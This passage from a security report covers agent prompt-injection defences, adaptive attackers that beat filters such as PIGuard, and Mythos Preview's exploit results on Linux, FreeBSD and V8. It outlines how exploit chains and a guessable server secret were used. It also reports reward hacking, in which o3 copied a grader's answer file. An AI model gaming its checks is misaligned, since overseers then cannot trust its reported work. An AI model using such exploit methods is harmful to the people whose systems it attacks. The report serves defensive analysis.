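It is also hard to write policies for agents that operate a screen, because the position of a click reveals little about what the click will do. CaMeL assumes tools with a clear meaning, such as one that sends an email. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss ceLLMate, a system for browser agents that checks the messages the browser sends to a website. These messages show what a click will do, but the website's operators have to help describe them.

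Despite their limits, defences that restrict actions seem to work better against attackers who adapt. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences in *AutoDojo* with an automated attacker that learned only whether each text had succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. The adaptive attacker succeeded more often against four of these, including PIGuard, where the rate rose from 0 to 28 per cent. It did no better against the fifth, Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls.

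Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user told the agent to do whatever the content said instead of naming an action. These requests are the hardest for CaMeL, because its privileged model has to write the program without reading the content.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and suggest building agents for narrower tasks. This suits an agent that pays invoices or sorts applications, since its developer knows most of the necessary steps. It helps much less when a user wants an agent to carry out a to-do list from a web page that strangers can edit. That user has to approve each item or move the list somewhere nobody else can change it.

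## When the attacker is itself an AI model

Many defences rely mainly on wasting an attacker's time. This works against a person, who gets tired and could be doing something else. An AI model can do much of the same work for a few dollars, so the value of such a defence depends on which part of the attack it slows down.

### Which costs a model lowers

An attacker can need 11,110 step attempts to complete a well-defended four-step chain. At ten minutes per attempt, that would take one person about 46 forty-hour weeks. A hundred copies of a model, each working at the same speed against the same defence, would need less than 19 hours.

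Running many copies of a model doesn't help against every defence. If an attacker has to guess a whole random 64-bit secret at once, rather than piece by piece, a million copies making 1,000 guesses a second each would still need about 290 years on average. A model also can't shorten a delay that the victim controls, such as the wait for someone to open a poisoned document, although it can wait for thousands of victims at once.

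A model can also supply expertise that an attacker lacks. A flaw that only lets an attacker read memory and one that only lets them write to it may each be useless alone, and combining them has usually taken a specialist. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations.

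### What Mythos Preview exploited and what it did not

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. The comparison shows that Mythos Preview is much better at turning flaws into exploits. It doesn't measure how often the model could take over a real user's computer, because the target was a test program that imitated part of the browser without its process sandbox or other layers of defence.

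Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen exploit chains, each combining two to four Linux kernel flaws, that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. In one chain, the first flaw revealed the kernel's randomised location in memory, the second let the attacker read a data structure the attack needed, and the third let the attacker write to memory the kernel had already released. In a separate test, the model chose 40 flaws from a list of 100 known ones and wrote working exploits for more than half. One exploit, which combined several flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

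The model also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network without an account. After several thousand scans of the code, it had not exploited any of them, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's defence in depth. This failure is as informative as the successes because the model and the kernel were the same in both cases. Anthropic does not say which protections prevented the remote exploits. One likely reason these attacks were harder is that an attacker with an account can run programs on the machine and so has many more ways to read kernel memory.

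Mythos Preview also failed to break out of a virtual machine. It found a flaw that let a program inside the virtual machine write to the host computer's memory, but could not build a working exploit from it.

A thousand runs searching for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is a fairer estimate of the cost of finding it. That estimate covers finding a way to crash machines, not a way to take control of them.

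### A missing canary and a secret anyone could work out

Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old buffer overflow in the file-sharing server of the FreeBSD operating system. The exploit gave an outsider complete control of the server.

FreeBSD's developers compile the kernel with stack canaries, but the compiler setting they used adds canaries only to functions that contain arrays of characters. The buffer in this overflow was an array of integers, so the compiler added no canary. A reviewer who saw that canaries were enabled might have assumed that the overflow was harmless. Carlini and colleagues noticed the gap only because the model tried to exploit the flaw. Agents' defences can have similar gaps, such as the external tools that the Codex sandbox does not cover.

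The server also rejected any request that lacked a valid secret identifier, which depended on the machine's ID and start time. An outsider would have had to search 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possibilities. At 1,000 guesses a second, this would take about 25 days on average, which is already feasible for an automated attack. Mythos Preview found that another function of the same server disclosed the machine's ID and approximate start time to anyone who asked, which left only a few values to try.

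The secret was long enough to look hard to guess, but it contained almost no randomness once an attacker knew what the server had calculated it from. A prompt separator would have the same weakness if a program derived it only from the time and a session number.

### What "friction" and "hard barrier" can mean

Carlini and colleagues argue that defences whose value comes mainly from "friction rather than hard barriers" may become considerably weaker against AI models. For example, the overflow in the FreeBSD exploit had room for only 200 bytes of an attack that needed more than 1,000. This limit made the attack tedious but did not prevent it, because the model split the attack across six requests.

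The post gives kernel address randomisation and W^X, a rule that no area of memory may be both writable and executable, as examples of hard barriers. Randomisation depends on a secret, so it is not a hard barrier in the sense used for agents, and the same post describes how the model defeated it with a read flaw. W^X is closer to one, but attackers can get around it by reusing code already in memory, as the FreeBSD exploit did.

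The distinction between friction and a hard barrier makes more sense if it describes what the attacker needs next. An attacker can overcome friction with more of the same work. Randomisation is a hard barrier, in this sense, to an attacker who can only write blindly to the kernel, as long as the secret is large and changes after every crash. Such an attacker gains little from working longer and needs something different, such as a flaw that reads memory. The Linux results fit this interpretation, although Anthropic has not shown that the remote attacks failed because the attacker lacked a read flaw.

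But a model can also search for the missing flaw. If a $20,000 search is likely to find one, randomisation adds only $20,000 to the cost of the attack. A stronger approach is to remove what the attacker wants. An agent on a machine with no passwords cannot disclose any, however many flaws a model finds there.

### How other models compared in May 2026

Two benchmarks published in May 2026 measured how well models turn known flaws into exploits. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, tested 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with all its normal protections on. Each model received the patch that fixed the flaw and had up to 300 turns. Automatic checks recorded its progress through five levels:

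1. It reaches the faulty code.
2. It triggers the flaw, for example by causing a crash.
3. It gains control over reads and writes inside the V8 sandbox, which confines JavaScript objects to one area of memory.
4. It reads or writes memory outside the sandbox.
5. It takes control of the program.

The third level corresponds to a partial primitive, one limited in where it can act. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the eight publicly available models regularly caused crashes, but only GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox, on a single flaw. It then ran arbitrary code only when it used OpenAI's own agent program. Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 18 of the 41 flaws, or 21 when the count includes runs in which the test program prompted the model to keep going or wrap up. The sandbox therefore stopped seven of the eight public models but failed to stop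 Mythos Preview on about half of the flaws.

For one flaw, Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits were unreliable. A reliable exploit probably causes fewer crashes, so defenders who watch for crashes may miss it.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could exploit 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. In the main test, the researchers turned off standard defences such as canaries and address randomisation, gave the models an input that triggered each flaw, and allowed two hours per task. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, though GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel, 22 to 12. Turning the defences on reduced success rates substantially, but not to zero.

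These counts include only exploits of the intended flaw. Mythos Preview broke into 226 of the targets when exploits of any flaw are counted, and a real attacker would not care which flaw worked.

Wang and colleagues also estimated costs for every model except Mythos Preview. The last column below shows the cost of all 898 tasks, including the failures, divided by the number of successes.

| Model | Flaws exploited | Average cost per task | Cost per exploit |
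|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

An exploit for a newly found flaw in a fully protected system would cost more. For comparison, Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw in the current version of V8. The researchers also had special access to models with safeguards switched off, so a criminal with an ordinary account might get refusals.

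### Attacks on whole networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole intrusion. Taking over one of its simulated company networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. No earlier model had finished it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer version also completed an attack on a second network, based on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

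AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that agents also performed better when given more computation, and that their performance had not levelled off.

But these networks had no active defenders, and the models were not penalised for triggering alerts. If each of the 32 steps had a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who then shut the attacker out, a model that otherwise succeeded in six attempts out of ten would succeed in only about 12 per cent. This calculation is only illustrative, but it shows why a long chain that takes few resources to attempt may still be hard to complete unnoticed.

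Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* describes a test of 18 American and Chinese models as autonomous attackers, scored from the network's own logs. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the network was defended and that only Claude Mythos gained full administrator control. The models had no supporting software in this test. According to the headline, adding a cheap piece of software erased the ranking, so testing models alone may underestimate what an attacker can do with a weaker model. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits from concern about such attacks.

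### How much depends on one model

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and David Lie object that Anthropic published its successes without the model's false alarm rate. Anthropic reported that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reviewed reports, but this does not show how many false alarms the model had raised before the review. If there were thousands, skilled people would still have to sort through them.

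The objection is stronger for lists of suspected flaws than for exploits, because an attacker can check an exploit by running it. In April, outsiders could not check most of Anthropic's claims because over 99 per cent of the flaws were unpatched and therefore secret. The two May benchmarks support the claim that Mythos Preview is unusually good at writing exploits, though Anthropic ran its own models in both.

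Schneier and Lie also report that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. They do not say whether Aisle only found the flaws or also exploited them. If it only found them, this is consistent with ExploitBench, where public models could trigger flaws but rarely got further. Carlini and colleagues themselves describe public models as very good at finding flaws. Defenders cannot rely on restricted access for long, because Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

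### When an agent exploits its own task environment

Sometimes there is no outside attacker, and the agent itself looks for a way around the rules. In reward hacking, a model exploits a weakness in how a program checks its work instead of doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log, which takes about eight tool calls. It found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them in two calls.

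Thaman then tested four ways of hardening the environment:

- Reduced file access removes answer files and anything else the task does not require.
- Randomised outputs change file names or add a random value that must appear in later results.
- Step verification checks that the agent really did the intermediate work.
- Hardened boundaries keep the grader outside the sandbox, protect its files and reject badly formed answers.

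| Measure | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomised outputs | 5.2% |
| Step verification | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Hardening barely changed the share of tasks completed, which went from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. If the four measures worked independently, multiplying their effects would predict an exploit rate of 1.3 per cent. The actual rate was slightly lower, so the measures showed no sign of failing together. Layering worked better here than it did for prompt filters, probably because each measure blocks a different kind of shortcut. Randomisation helped least on its own, while the two most effective measures took files or permissions away from the agent.

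However, nobody had told these models to look for exploits. The 0.8 per cent is the rate at which they took shortcuts during ordinary work, and a model instructed to break the environment might succeed more often. Part of the reduction also followed from the test's design, because reading the grader's answer file counted as an exploit and one measure removed that file.

Making the legitimate tasks harder raised the exploit rate for every model, even though the available shortcuts stayed the same. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the second increase could be due to chance. An environment that looks safe on easy tasks may therefore be less safe on difficult ones. Thaman also expects hardening to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

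### Which agent defences depend on the attacker's patience

Most of these results concern memory flaws, which an attacker can study on their own computer for as long as they like. Attacks on someone else's agent often give less feedback. The table therefore separates what researchers have tested with automated attackers from what is only an inference.

| Defence | What the attacker has to keep doing | Evidence |
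|---|---|---|
| Text markers, filters and training against injection | Rewrite the attack text | Tested: an automated search beat most of them, often within a few dozen queries |
| Hidden-key tests and second runs | Find text that behaves differently during the check | Tested: automated attackers got past DataSentinel and MELON |
| Lists of permitted web domains | Look for a permitted service that forwards data | Partly tested: Cato's researchers used AI agents to refine their attacks on Copilot |
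| Filters on command options | Read manuals and try combinations of options | Inference |
| Bans after repeated failures | Open new accounts | Inference |

The inference is strongest for command filters, because a model can test every documented option on its own copy of the agent without alerting anyone. It is weaker for bans, because opening a new account may require a payment or proof of identity, which a model cannot provide just by working longer.

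An attacking model should not be able to defeat CaMeL's interpreter, or a ledger that records where data came from, by repeatedly rewording planted text. But both are programs and may contain bugs. A model that can find bugs in operating systems could probably find some in these programs, or mistakes in the policies developers write for them. This too is an inference, because the published tests of these defences used planted text and did not try to exploit bugs in their code.

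Human approval depends on the reviewer's patience. An automated attacker could keep producing plausible requests until a tired reviewer accepted one. Nobody has measured how quickly this would happen, but each request would take the attacker very little effort and use up some of the reviewer's time.
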